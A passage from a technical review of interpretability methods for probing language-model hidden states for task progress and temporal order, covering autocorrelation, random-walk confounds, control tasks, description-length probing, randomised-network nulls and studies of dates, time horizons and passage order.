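n_eff = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

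where ρ_k is the autocorrelation at lag k, meaning the correlation between values k tokens apart. If each value keeps a fraction ρ of the previous one and adds fresh noise, then ρ_k = ρ^k and the formula becomes n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With 1,000 tokens and ρ = 0.99, the effective sample size is about 5. With ρ = 0.9, it is about 53.

For a correlation between two slow signals, the formula uses the product of their autocorrelations in place of ρ_k. If the signals are unrelated and each has ρ = 0.99, 1,000 tokens provide about as much information as 10 independent observations. Chance correlations are then typically around 0.32 in size, ten times the 0.03 expected if the tokens were independent.

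The formula fails for a random walk or a steady trend because the autocorrelations don't fade within the trace. Recording more tokens from the same trace then adds little independent evidence. For progress probes, it is safest to count problems instead of tokens. To estimate a score's margin of error, a researcher can resample whole problems with replacement and measure how much the recomputed score varies.

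### Random walks that passed as value neurons

Neuroscientists have met this problem in research on the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Many studies had reported that neurons there represent *action values*, an animal's running estimates of the reward from each available action. The usual evidence was a correlation between a neuron's firing and one of these estimates over a session of several hundred trials. But firing rates drift, and value estimates change slowly as the animal learns.

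Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the standard test for action-value neurons to neurons that could not have been tracking action values. They simulated an animal choosing between two actions and estimated the value of each action on every trial. They also simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed random walks unrelated to the task. A neuron passed if its firing was significantly related to exactly one of the two values, which should happen by chance a little less than 10 per cent of the time. They also ran the test on real recordings, paired with values from simulated sessions.

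| Neurons | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Simulated, built to encode one action value | 42% |
| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia (the striatum and connected regions) | 43% |

The test passed random walks as often as it passed genuine value neurons. Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not help. For random walks, the share of false positives should rise with more trials, because a weaker relationship is enough to pass the test as the apparent sample grows.

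Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested whether a neuron's firing fits the values from its own session better than values from other sessions. The other sessions' values change just as slowly, so slow change alone gives no advantage. About 10 per cent of the random-walk neurons passed, as expected by chance, compared with 29 per cent of the simulated value neurons. When the researchers reanalysed recordings from an earlier study of rats, the share of apparent value neurons fell from 32 to 3.6 per cent.

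This shows that a literature can be based on a comparison that smooth, unrelated signals pass easily. It doesn't prove that the striatum lacks action values, because the stricter test misses most of the simulated value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude only that the claim needs new experiments.

### Why shuffled labels are easy to beat

A common way to test a probe is to shuffle the labels, refit it and compare the scores. This test is too weak for smooth signals. In a long, high-dimensional random walk, a straight line in time accounts for about 60 per cent of the total variance. Shuffling the time labels of a 1,000-step walk reduces this to about 0.1 per cent. But shuffling destroys the smoothness along with the order, so the drop shows only that neighbouring states resemble each other.

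In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) had this problem with small networks trained to solve equations from physics. When they tested significance by shuffling physical quantities across points in space and time, every quantity they tested passed by more than five standard deviations. They concluded that shuffling was not a useful test and instead used other networks for comparison, some untrained and some trained on different equations.

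The two shuffled-label controls that Merzouk and colleagues used for remaining length have the same limitation, because a probe that relied on a drift shared by all answers would outperform both.

A better null model keeps the smoothness and removes only the relationship in question. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), based on recordings from 139 mice, uses several such nulls because recording probes can shift slowly in the brain and create drift. For the side on which a stimulus appeared, the null uses new stimulus sequences generated by the same random process as the real ones. For the speed at which a mouse turned a wheel, it uses "imposter" sessions, which pair one mouse's brain activity with wheel movements from other sessions, including those of other mice.

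Meshulam and colleagues split trials between training and test sets at random, which lets a decoder benefit from drift. A decoder trained on imposter data (wheel movements from other sessions) gets the same benefit, so the difference between the real and imposter scores is still informative. Decoders predicted the speed of the imposter movements better than their velocity (speed with a direction), which the researchers attribute to speed following a more similar course from trial to trial. A shared time course can therefore make even the wrong target decodable.

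### Nulls for a target that always rises

Progress climbs from near 0 to 1 in every trace, which makes it the extreme case of a stereotyped target. The standard nulls therefore need some adapting.

For the mice's body movements, Meshulam and colleagues shifted one signal in time relative to the other and checked whether the correlation was highest at the true alignment. This test suits signals that go up and down. A straight ramp stays straight when shifted, so its correlation with the readout hardly changes. Shifting could still test the irregular part of a readout, for example by checking whether its jumps line up with the places where a model changes its approach.

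A probe for remaining length can be tested by scoring its predictions against the remaining length of another trace. The test needs absolute error rather than correlation, because within a single trace the true and swapped targets differ only by a constant and so give the same correlation. Suppose two answers run to 100 and 200 tokens. At token 10, the true remaining lengths are 90 and 190. A predictor that only counts tokens would predict 140 for both and be off by 50 with either the true or the swapped lengths. A probe with perfect information about each answer would have an error of 0 with the true lengths and 100 with the swapped ones. The gap between the true and swapped errors therefore measures how much information the probe's predictions contain about the particular trace. Swapping between answers to the same question also removes the advantage of knowing the topic.

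A researcher can run the whole analysis on simulated walks, which are artificial traces with the same lengths, step sizes and smoothness as the real ones. This is especially useful for PCA plots and single-trace examples, which have no held-out trace to guard against independent drift. To imitate shared drift as well, the researcher can add the average real state at each token number to the simulated walks. A probe trained on these combined walks shows how well a probe can perform using position and smoothness alone.

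Surrogate data are artificial data that keep selected statistics of the real data. To test whether the similarity between nearby tokens changed along a text, Lubana and colleagues replaced every similarity at a given distance with the average for that distance. This kept the overall autocorrelation and removed only its dependence on position.

A different experimental design can also break the link between the target and slow change. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an experiment that mixed trials with different reward probabilities in random order and related firing to those probabilities. The analysis identified 59 per cent of the value neurons but only 8.5 per cent of the random walks, about the chance level. Researchers can't put the tokens of a text in random order without destroying it, but they can assign its length at random, for instance by asking for the same story in 100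 or 400 words. Topic and position would then be unrelated to the length the model was aiming for. Because the prompt would still contain the requested number, a probe might combine that number with the token count, so the experiment would also need to test whether the model combines the two itself.

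## How much of the score belongs to the probe, and how much to training?

Token position, typical length and drift are features of the traces. A good score can also come from the probe, which may have learned the task itself, or from the network's architecture, which passes on much of its input even without training. Researchers developed most of the checks for both while probing for grammar, and the checks need some changes before they can be used for progress.

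### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn by memorising. Their real task was to label each word with its part of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an older language model built on recurrent networks. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept it fixed. If "run" drew the adjective tag, it counted as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Because words recur, memorising also works on new sentences. They then define

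selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest network gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but was far better at memorising, so its extra accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

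Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe was relying on it.

Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective one tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference would be too strong for progress, because a probe that only counted tokens would do badly on random word labels and so look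 highly selective.

### How many bits the labels cost

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. Imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length in bits is

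L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. A regularity that the probe picks up from few examples makes the code short.

Suppose 1,000 progress labels in ten bins are sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 332 bits. If the second block takes 1 bit per label and the third takes 0.5, the total is 982 bits. With different hidden states, the second block might take 3 bits per label and the third 0.5, for a total of 1,782 bits. The probe's accuracy after training on 500 labels could be the same in both cases. For real traces, each block should contain whole problems. Otherwise, neighbouring tokens could be split between blocks, and the later blocks would take too few bits.

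Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe on ELMo's word embeddings, which contain no context. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Of the ten probe settings they tried on this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

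Code length also separated trained from untrained layers more clearly than accuracy did. On a larger dataset, accuracy was 97.8 per cent with ELMo's first trained layer and 95.7 per cent with random weights above the embeddings. The code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively.

Their second version of the code sends the probe's weights explicitly, and its results agreed with those of the first. Both versions still need the other controls, because token position is a simple regularity and would also give a short code.

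### No more information than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too good. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T, a text S and the hidden states R that a network computes from it,

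I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

because processing cannot add information about the label. If different texts always produce different states, someone could in principle recover the text from the states, and the two sides are equal. Exact coincidences between vectors of real numbers are so unlikely that this is a mild assumption.

By this argument, a perfect probe for remaining length would measure how well the text so far predicts the length of the rest. Its score would depend on how the model writes, but it would be the same for any network that read the text and gave different inputs different hidden states, even an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues similarly conclude that with perfect probes for grammar, we would learn about language but not about the representations.

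Real probes are far from perfect, so they measure how easily a particular kind of probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but do not offer one. Description length is one candidate for that definition. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead treats probing as a trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and argues that either one alone is easy to game.

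Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. This objection is fair for parts of speech. For progress, though, one of the main rival explanations for a high score is that the probe has memorised which words tend to come late, so penalising memorisation is useful.

### Encoded but not needed

A network can also encode information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense on sentences in both past and present.

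For one type of network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 after training on the same amount of mixed data. Guessing would give 50. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still almost the same for both kinds of training.

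In a simpler experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c into half of the strings at random. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded less of this irrelevant information.

A similar test for position could involve training a small model on random sequences that end with the same probability after every token. Counting tokens would then not help the model predict the next token or the end of the sequence. A probe could very likely still recover the count, since even untrained transformers have position information in their hidden states.

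### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the people's emotions. Their analysis had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that similar false findings are common in work on neural networks, and proposes running every analysis on networks known to lack the mechanism in question. With B such null models,

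p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 2 of 100 randomised networks match or beat the real score, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty randomised networks can be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks:

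- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Every layer of BERT beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the randomised copies.
- **Latitude and longitude of places.** In a small Pythia model, the word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers on top lowered it to about 0.38, while the last trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

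The sentiment test measures what training adds for this particular probe, so the result doesn't mean that BERT doesn't represent sentiment. The probe used only 1,000 sentences and averaged the hidden states over each one. Even when the words are transformed at random, this average still reflects which words are present.

Different null models isolate different contributions to the score. Randomising every weight removes everything learned. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers above them, as in the test on places, shows what those layers learned. A partly trained copy shows whether the signal appeared early or late in training. Another null on the paper's list, a random rotation of the hidden states, cannot work for an ordinary linear or ridge probe, because refitting the probe rotates its weights in the same way and gives exactly the same score.

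Networks trained on a different problem can also serve as nulls. One of Patil and colleagues' networks had learned to solve a fluid equation, and a linear probe recovered one term of that equation with an R² of 0.66. At least 95 per cent of the null networks scored below 0.08, so training on the right problem clearly mattered here.

For progress, the randomised model should process traces that the trained model wrote, since an untrained model's own output would be gibberish of arbitrary length. The words and labels are then the same for both models.

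*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared stages of training in a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The controller was built on a vision-language model, and linear probes could read the share of time remaining from that model before any training on robot data. The probes did substantially better after large-scale robot training, but further training on the test tasks made little difference.

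The same study suggests that a probe can score well using information already in the input. At the first layer of the controller's language model, a linear probe for progress had an R² of 0.95. But when the researchers changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple and kept the same images, the probe's readings hardly changed. The probe was probably detecting how far the movement in the images had gone, whether or not it was the movement requested.

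### A scrambled scale for progress

Hewitt and Liang's idea can be adapted to progress by attaching the random labels to stages of a trace instead of words. The researcher cuts every trace into ten equal stages and gives each stage a number from 1 to 10 in a random order, which stays the same for all training and test traces. One linear regression learns the true numbering and another learns the scrambled one. If the second does nearly as well on held-out problems, the probe can attach any value to any stage, and its success with the true numbering is no evidence of order. (A classifier would not do, since renaming its bins changes nothing.)

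The expected control score has a simple form. The average states of ten stages can differ along at most nine independent directions. If they differ along K directions, and the scatter around the averages is negligible, then over all possible orders a linear probe accounts for an average share of

K/9

of the variance in the scrambled numbers. Stages on a straight line give 0.11, stages that spread over three directions give 0.33, and stages that use all nine give 1. An R² of 0.9 for the true order would be strong evidence of order if the control scored 0.11, and very weak evidence if it scored 0.85.

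Hidden states change gradually, so a probe easily scores higher on the true order than on most scrambled ones. A harder control gives neighbouring stages similar numbers, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2. A straight line through the stages accounts for only 2 per cent of the variance in these numbers, but a probe could still fit them well if the states drift along a curved path. If a probe scores as high on this control as on the true order, its score reflects smooth change rather than a preferred direction for progress.

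The closest published work is a pair of controls by Mehrafarin and Konstas. They took hidden states from a chain of reasoning and inserted them one at a time into a run where the model had to answer directly. Their probe predicts from the inserted state whether the answer will be correct. States from early in a chain led to correct answers more often, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting each state's position in the chain.

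In one control, the researchers gave every position in the chain a fixed random label. In the other, they exchanged the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and particular questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with the random labels, and 0.552 with the exchanged labels. The probe could partly read position, but position explained little of its success.

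Exchanging labels would also work for progress. Traces would swap their progress values at the same token count, such as token 300. A probe trained on the swapped labels could learn only the average progress at each token count, so the difference between its error and the real probe's error would measure how much information about progress the hidden states add to the token count.

Each control excludes a different explanation:

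| Control | Explanation it excludes | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled number for each stage | The probe can give any stage any value | Token counting, shared drift |
| Labels exchanged at the same token number | Token counting | Topic and typical length |
| Labels shuffled among all tokens | Leakage, or a fit to noise | Any difference between early and late tokens |
| Random directions | Almost any direction would show progress | The probe's search for a good direction |
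| Random weights | Architecture and input are enough | General features learned in training, which the probe combines |
| Input-only features | Simple features of the text are enough | Subtler features of the text |

Fully shuffled labels are a weak control, since any smooth signal beats them easily. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) suggests a convenient score for comparing a regression with such a control:

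error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

For Merzouk and colleagues' remaining-length probe, this gives 0.48 when the control is the copy trained on labels shuffled across answers. The constant median would give 0.51, so the shuffled copy adds little to the simpler comparison.

Testing a single random direction is also lenient, because the real probe's direction was fitted across thousands of dimensions and the random one was not fitted at all. If progress accounts for 5 per cent of the total variance of the states, a random direction typically gives an R² of a few per cent. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a stronger test, which projects the hidden states onto 64 random directions and trains a new probe on the result. A high score on this test would suggest that the information is spread widely across the state.

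The same paper's input-only control replaces the hidden states with weighted counts of short character sequences in the text. For progress, those counts should stop at the current token. The text predictor should also be simple. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that an ideal predictor using the text would always match or beat any probe, so a probe losing to a very powerful text model would not show that the hidden states lack an estimate of progress.

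### When a linear probe fails

When a linear probe fails, the hidden state may still hold the information in a nonlinear form. Suppose two entries of the hidden state are each either 1 or −1, and they are equal late in a trace and opposite early on. If each entry is 1 half the time at both stages, every weighted sum of the two has the same average early and late, so a linear regression finds nothing. But the product of the entries is always 1 late and −1 early. Hewitt and Liang found a milder case in ELMo when they probed for grammatical links between words. A simple bilinear probe scored 89.0 per cent, and a network with two hidden layers scored 93.9.

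Too little training data can also lower a probe's score. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For parts of speech in Turkish, they estimated that BERT was 0.13 bits behind fastText, although in theory BERT's states contain at least as much information as word identity alone. They attribute the deficit to the difficulty of learning the right function from a limited dataset. Noisy labels lower scores too. Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained their progress probe at a deeper layer to make it respond to the instruction, and they labelled every run with a swapped instruction as having made no progress. The probe's R² on ordinary runs was only 0.33, which they attribute to both the crude labels and the deeper layer.

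The information might also be in another layer or spread over several tokens, as with the answer probes that worked only when they pooled many states. Some targets are partly unpredictable, so even a perfect probe would score low on them.

A linear probe's failure to recover progress is more informative if the same probe, trained on the same amount of data, can recover something known to be in those states, such as the current word. The failure then suggests that no single direction at that layer gives easy access to progress, and that the next layer therefore could not get it through one simple linear readout. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because a model cannot rely on information it does not have. But that inference requires strong evidence of absence, so a researcher who claims that progress is missing should try the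 most powerful probe the data can support. A linear probe is the stricter test of a claim that progress is easy to read.

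## Do models also order dates, events in a text and training data?

A probe might also recover orders unrelated to the model's own output, such as which of two people died first, which passage of a novel came earlier, or which facts the model learned most recently. A probe can't find a death date by counting tokens, because a name takes up about as many tokens whether the person died in 1200 or in 1900. But common names differ between periods, and far more text exists about some periods than others, so the probe could use these differences instead. For training order, the main alternative explanation is familiarity, since a model may recall recent material better.

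### Dates of people, works and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark collected three sets of dated items: 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name or headline through Llama-2 models and fitted a ridge regression to predict the date from the hidden state at the last token. The table gives the R² on held-out items, using hidden states from 60 per cent of the way through each model's layers.

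| Model | Year of death | Release date | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

If the headlines were spread evenly over the eleven years, an R² of 0.746 would mean a typical error of about 1.6 years. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the largest model's scores by less than 0.01.

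Some of this accuracy probably comes from wording. One headline mentions socially distanced pilgrims in Mecca, which points to the 2020 pandemic, and a name like Blanche of Castile suggests the Middle Ages even to a reader who has never heard of her. The fit improved through the first half of the layers, so the model seems to add information beyond the wording. However, the last token's state initially contains information about only that token, such as "Castile", so part of the improvement may come from attention bringing in the rest of the name. A baseline that predicts dates from the spelling of names would show how much of the accuracy wording could explain.

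Asking for the date in the prompt made little or no difference to the probe's scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than the researchers expected. For headlines, the probe did better when they added a full stop to the end and used the hidden state there, perhaps because the model collects information about a sentence at that point.

As with latitudes and countries, the model might have only a separate feature for each century, with the probe supplying the dates. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one century, decade or year at a time from the probe's training. They scored each prediction by the share of items whose own predictions lay closer to the true date. Random predictions score 0.5 on this measure, and lower is better. For Llama-2-70B, the averages were:

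| Items | Withheld period | Error with the period in training | Error with the period withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probe placed periods withheld from its training almost as well as those it had trained on. In the same test on a world map, withholding a country more than doubled the error, from 0.071 to 0.164. The results for dates are good evidence against a set of unrelated features, one per century. The researchers concede that these results don't rule out features whose boundaries fall elsewhere. The results also don't rule out that the probe relies on something else that changes gradually over time. Fashions in names change slowly, for example, so a probe trained on the eleventh and thirteenth centuries might place a twelfth-century name between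 them for that reason alone.

The evidence for order is stronger than the evidence for a calendar scale. For the largest model, leaving a whole kind of work, such as books, out of the probe's training data raised the error on that kind from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the works roughly in order but shifted them in time. Gurnee and Tegmark also restricted the probe to the leading principal components of the hidden states. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R².

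### Is a decodable date a model of time?

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as evidence that language models learn the "basic ingredients" of a world model. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) wrote that it was "unwarranted" to conclude that models learn temporal world models. In their view, a world model is an agent's ability to simulate physical dynamics internally, and recovering a date from a name is not evidence of that ability.

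The objection is right about the term, but it is partly aimed at a claim Gurnee and Tegmark don't make, since they say that their representations are not a dynamic causal model. A probe would also succeed on a table of dates, which is not a model of time. It would be more useful to know whether the language model can reason with the dates.

Qiu and colleagues tested a related ability with questions about the order of events in short texts. They took 224 yes-or-no questions containing "before" or "after" and made a second version of each with the other word. If the Obama administration joined the West before 12 June, it did not join after 12 June, so giving the same answer to both versions is inconsistent. Llama-2-70B did this for 92 per cent of the pairs without worked examples in the prompt and 66 per cent with them. The rate was 49 per cent for the version trained for conversation and 27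 per cent for GPT-4.

These figures come from 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones. They show that a model with decodable dates can still be very poor at distinguishing "before" from "after". However, one study concerned dates that the model had learned in training, and the other concerned events in a text it had just read. A closer comparison would be to ask a model which of two people died first and check whether its mistakes match the probe's.

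### How far apart two years seem

*The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines the spacing of years as well as their order. The researchers had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, a million ratings per model. They subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, then compared three formulas for predicting it.

The first formula treats years as ordinary numbers and takes the difference of their logarithms. The second counts how many digits one would have to change. The third measures each year from a reference point, which the researchers fixed at 2025. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of 2025, it gives

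distance = | log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j| |

and for years on opposite sides it adds the two logarithms instead of subtracting them.

By this formula, 1925 and 1975 are log(100/50) = 0.69 apart, while 1725 and 1775 are only log(300/250) = 0.18 apart, so the older pair should seem more alike even though both pairs span 50 years. With the ordinary logarithm of the years, the distances are almost the same, at 0.026 and 0.029. The reference formula fitted the ratings best for most models. When the prompt called the same values "numbers" instead of "years", the ordinary logarithm was the best predictor for most models, so the word "year" changed how the models compared the values.

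The reference point is less certain. Li and colleagues also looked for the year around which each model rated neighbouring years as least alike. Five models had a fairly clear low point in similarity, at 2010, 2011, 2012, 2020 and 2024, all earlier than the fixed reference point of 2025. The researchers kept 2025 because they thought a fitted value would mix time with other properties of the digits.

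Li and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the three distances from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In the early layers of the Qwen models, the ordinary logarithmic distance was the easiest of the three to recover, while in later layers it was the distance from 2025. In the larger Llama models, the distance from 2025 became as easy to recover as the logarithmic distance by the final layers. They interpret this as a progression from numbers to an abstract sense of time.

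In the late layers, the probe could simply be reading the model's coming answer. At that token the model is about to write its similarity rating, which in most models follows the distance from 2025. Han and colleagues' probes similarly recovered the next option the model would name. Running the probe on sentences that mention two years without asking for a comparison would help test this. A strict test should also hold out whole years, since each year appears in about a thousand pairs.

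Li and colleagues also found a possible source of the pattern in the training text. They gave the same years to three embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. The vectors for the distant past lay close together, as did those for the distant future. They suggest that text about the future contains fewer distinct events, which makes the years harder to tell apart. Distances from "now" could therefore reflect how much people have written about each year. Comparing famous years with obscure ones equally far from the present could separate the effect of distance from the effect of how much has been written.

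### Short and long time horizons

A time horizon is the length of time a plan or event spans, such as an afternoon or a decade. Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, probed for it in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model wrote their test sentences in two styles.

In the explicit style, the short and long versions differ only in a time phrase, such as whether a household should allocate funds to emergency savings "this afternoon" or "in five years". In the implicit style, the activity itself indicates the time horizon. The household is "covering seasonal utility costs" in the short version and "developing a tax-optimized estate plan" in the long one. The researchers banned a long list of time words from the implicit sentences, but "seasonal" evidently remained.

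Removing duplicates left 7,469 sets of explicit sentences and 6,397 sets of implicit ones. At its best layer, a linear probe distinguished short from long with 98.8 to 99.5 per cent accuracy in every model and both styles. Gupta and Shenk ran three controls at every layer, and the table gives the range of averages across the models.

| Control | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 49.6–50.5% | 49.4–50.2% |
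| Random direction in place of the probe's | 48.0–53.1% | 49.2–52.2% |
| Probe restricted to a few dimensions | 89.6–92.7% | 85.8–87.7% |

The controls show that the probe needed real labels and a well-chosen direction, and that most of the signal fits in a small subspace, but they do not show that the signal is about time. The explicit sentences use only seven short phrases and six long ones, so a probe could learn which phrase belongs to which group and pass all three controls.

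Pythia-12B shows that such a result may mean little. Gupta and Shenk gave the model two examples and asked it to label the explicit sentences as short or long. It was right 62.7 per cent of the time, while a probe on its hidden states reached 99.0 per cent. The model clearly registered the phrases, but it could hardly sort them by duration when asked.

The implicit sentences are better evidence because no fixed set of phrases separates the classes. In all seven models, the probe's accuracy also peaked deeper in the network for these sentences than for explicit ones, which is expected if the model first has to infer what the activity involves. But an estate plan is also more ambitious and less routine than a utility bill, and a probe could use either difference instead of duration. Training the probe on one style and testing it on the other would help, since a list of phrases could not transfer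 to the implicit sentences.

A second dataset has ten horizons, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years", in sentences that are otherwise identical. Gupta and Shenk averaged the states for each horizon and projected the averages onto the direction of the short-versus-long probe. The projection rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of days, with an average R² between 0.905 and 0.954 depending on the model. Four of the ten phrases, including "in a decade", had appeared in the probe's training data, but all four were labelled long, so the labels did not give their order.

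The researchers conclude that the states encode duration on a logarithmic scale and not just the order of the horizons, but the two are barely distinguishable in their data. The ten horizons were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the logarithm of the days has a correlation of 0.995 with the ranks 1 to 10. The researchers compared the two fits using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs goodness of fit against the number of parameters. The logarithm scored better by 2.6 to 4.8 points, but by their own rule any difference of up to 6 is inconclusive. A set of horizons such as one, two, three and four days and fifty years would separate the hypotheses much better, because its logarithms would be far less evenly spaced than its ranks.

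Most of the attention heads with the clearest encoding of the horizon did not affect the output, which is another reason not to assume that the model uses the direction to track time.

### Which passage of a novel came first

The order of passages in a text is a different probing target from the order of the events they describe. Qiu and colleagues found that sentence order in ordinary text follows event order only weakly, because writers often go back to earlier events. A model's hidden states may therefore encode where a passage stood in the text but not when its events took place.

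*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* tested memory for the order of passages in a text. Two Llama 3.1 models received the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens, followed by two 50-word passages from it, and had to say which passage came first in the novel. For comparison, 97 people who had recently finished the novel answered the same kind of question.

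Both models and people did little better than guessing on passages close together and improved as the distance grew. The models reached at least 70 per cent accuracy on widely separated passages. They did about as well on copies of the novel in which the researchers had shuffled blocks of four sentences. Shuffling destroys most of the plot, so the models can't have depended on following the story to work out the order.

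The researchers looked for the source of this ability in individual attention heads. For every token, a head produces a *value vector*, which holds the content that later tokens receive when they attend to that token. The head's output at a later token is a weighted average of these vectors. When a passage from the novel reappears in the question, a head could attend to the original copy and bring forward its value vectors, along with any information they contain about where the passage appeared.

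To find such a record, the researchers gave the model a sequence of 60,000 random English nouns. They averaged each head's vectors over short segments, took the first principal component of those averages, and chose its sign so that it increased along the sequence. A slow random drift could also produce a rising first component, so they tested whether the same direction put segments in order in new texts: a House of Commons transcript and four shuffled copies of the novel.

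The researchers also required the direction to work both when the model first read a segment and when the segment reappeared in the question. In each model, one head scored far higher than the rest on this combined test. In the smaller model, this head was in layer 8 and placed an average of 64 per cent of its attention on the original passage during recall. The researchers call the process *reinstatement* because the head brings back the record of position that the model formed while reading.

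Independent drift cannot explain this result, because a direction fitted on one sequence of nouns would then fail on parliamentary debates. The direction is also not just a by-product of the explicit position signal. When the researchers switched off rotary position embedding in the smaller model, the ordering became stronger, and the direction they found was still similar to the original one (cosine similarity 0.69). A randomly initialised model showed little sign of the ordering. An untrained transformer's position information lies mostly in the spread of its states, so training seems to have turned that information into a form a linear readout can use.

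The direction probably encodes how far into the prompt a passage appeared. That is the right quantity for this task, and removing the direction during recall lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent. But in the shuffled novels, the direction followed the order on the page rather than the order of events in the story, so it would presumably place a flashback after the scene that introduces it.

### An item's place in a list

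Researchers can vary the content and order of a list independently. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) used prompts that place 20 objects in 20 lettered boxes, with sentences like "the hat is in Box C". They trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at each box letter to predict the item's place, from 1 to 20. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

If hats usually came third, the classifier could score well by recognising hats. The researchers therefore assigned the objects to places at random in every prompt. For comparison, they trained a second classifier to name the object in each box, with 82 possible answers.

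One experiment compared three small models with the same number of parameters and training settings to test how the architecture affects a model's record of position in the text. The first model applies rotary position embedding in every layer and lets every layer attend to the whole text. The second restricts half of its layers to a window of 128 tokens. The third has the same windows and also removes the position signal from the layers that attend to the whole text.

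| Model | Place in the list | Object in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Position signal everywhere, no windows | 94.8% | 99.0% |
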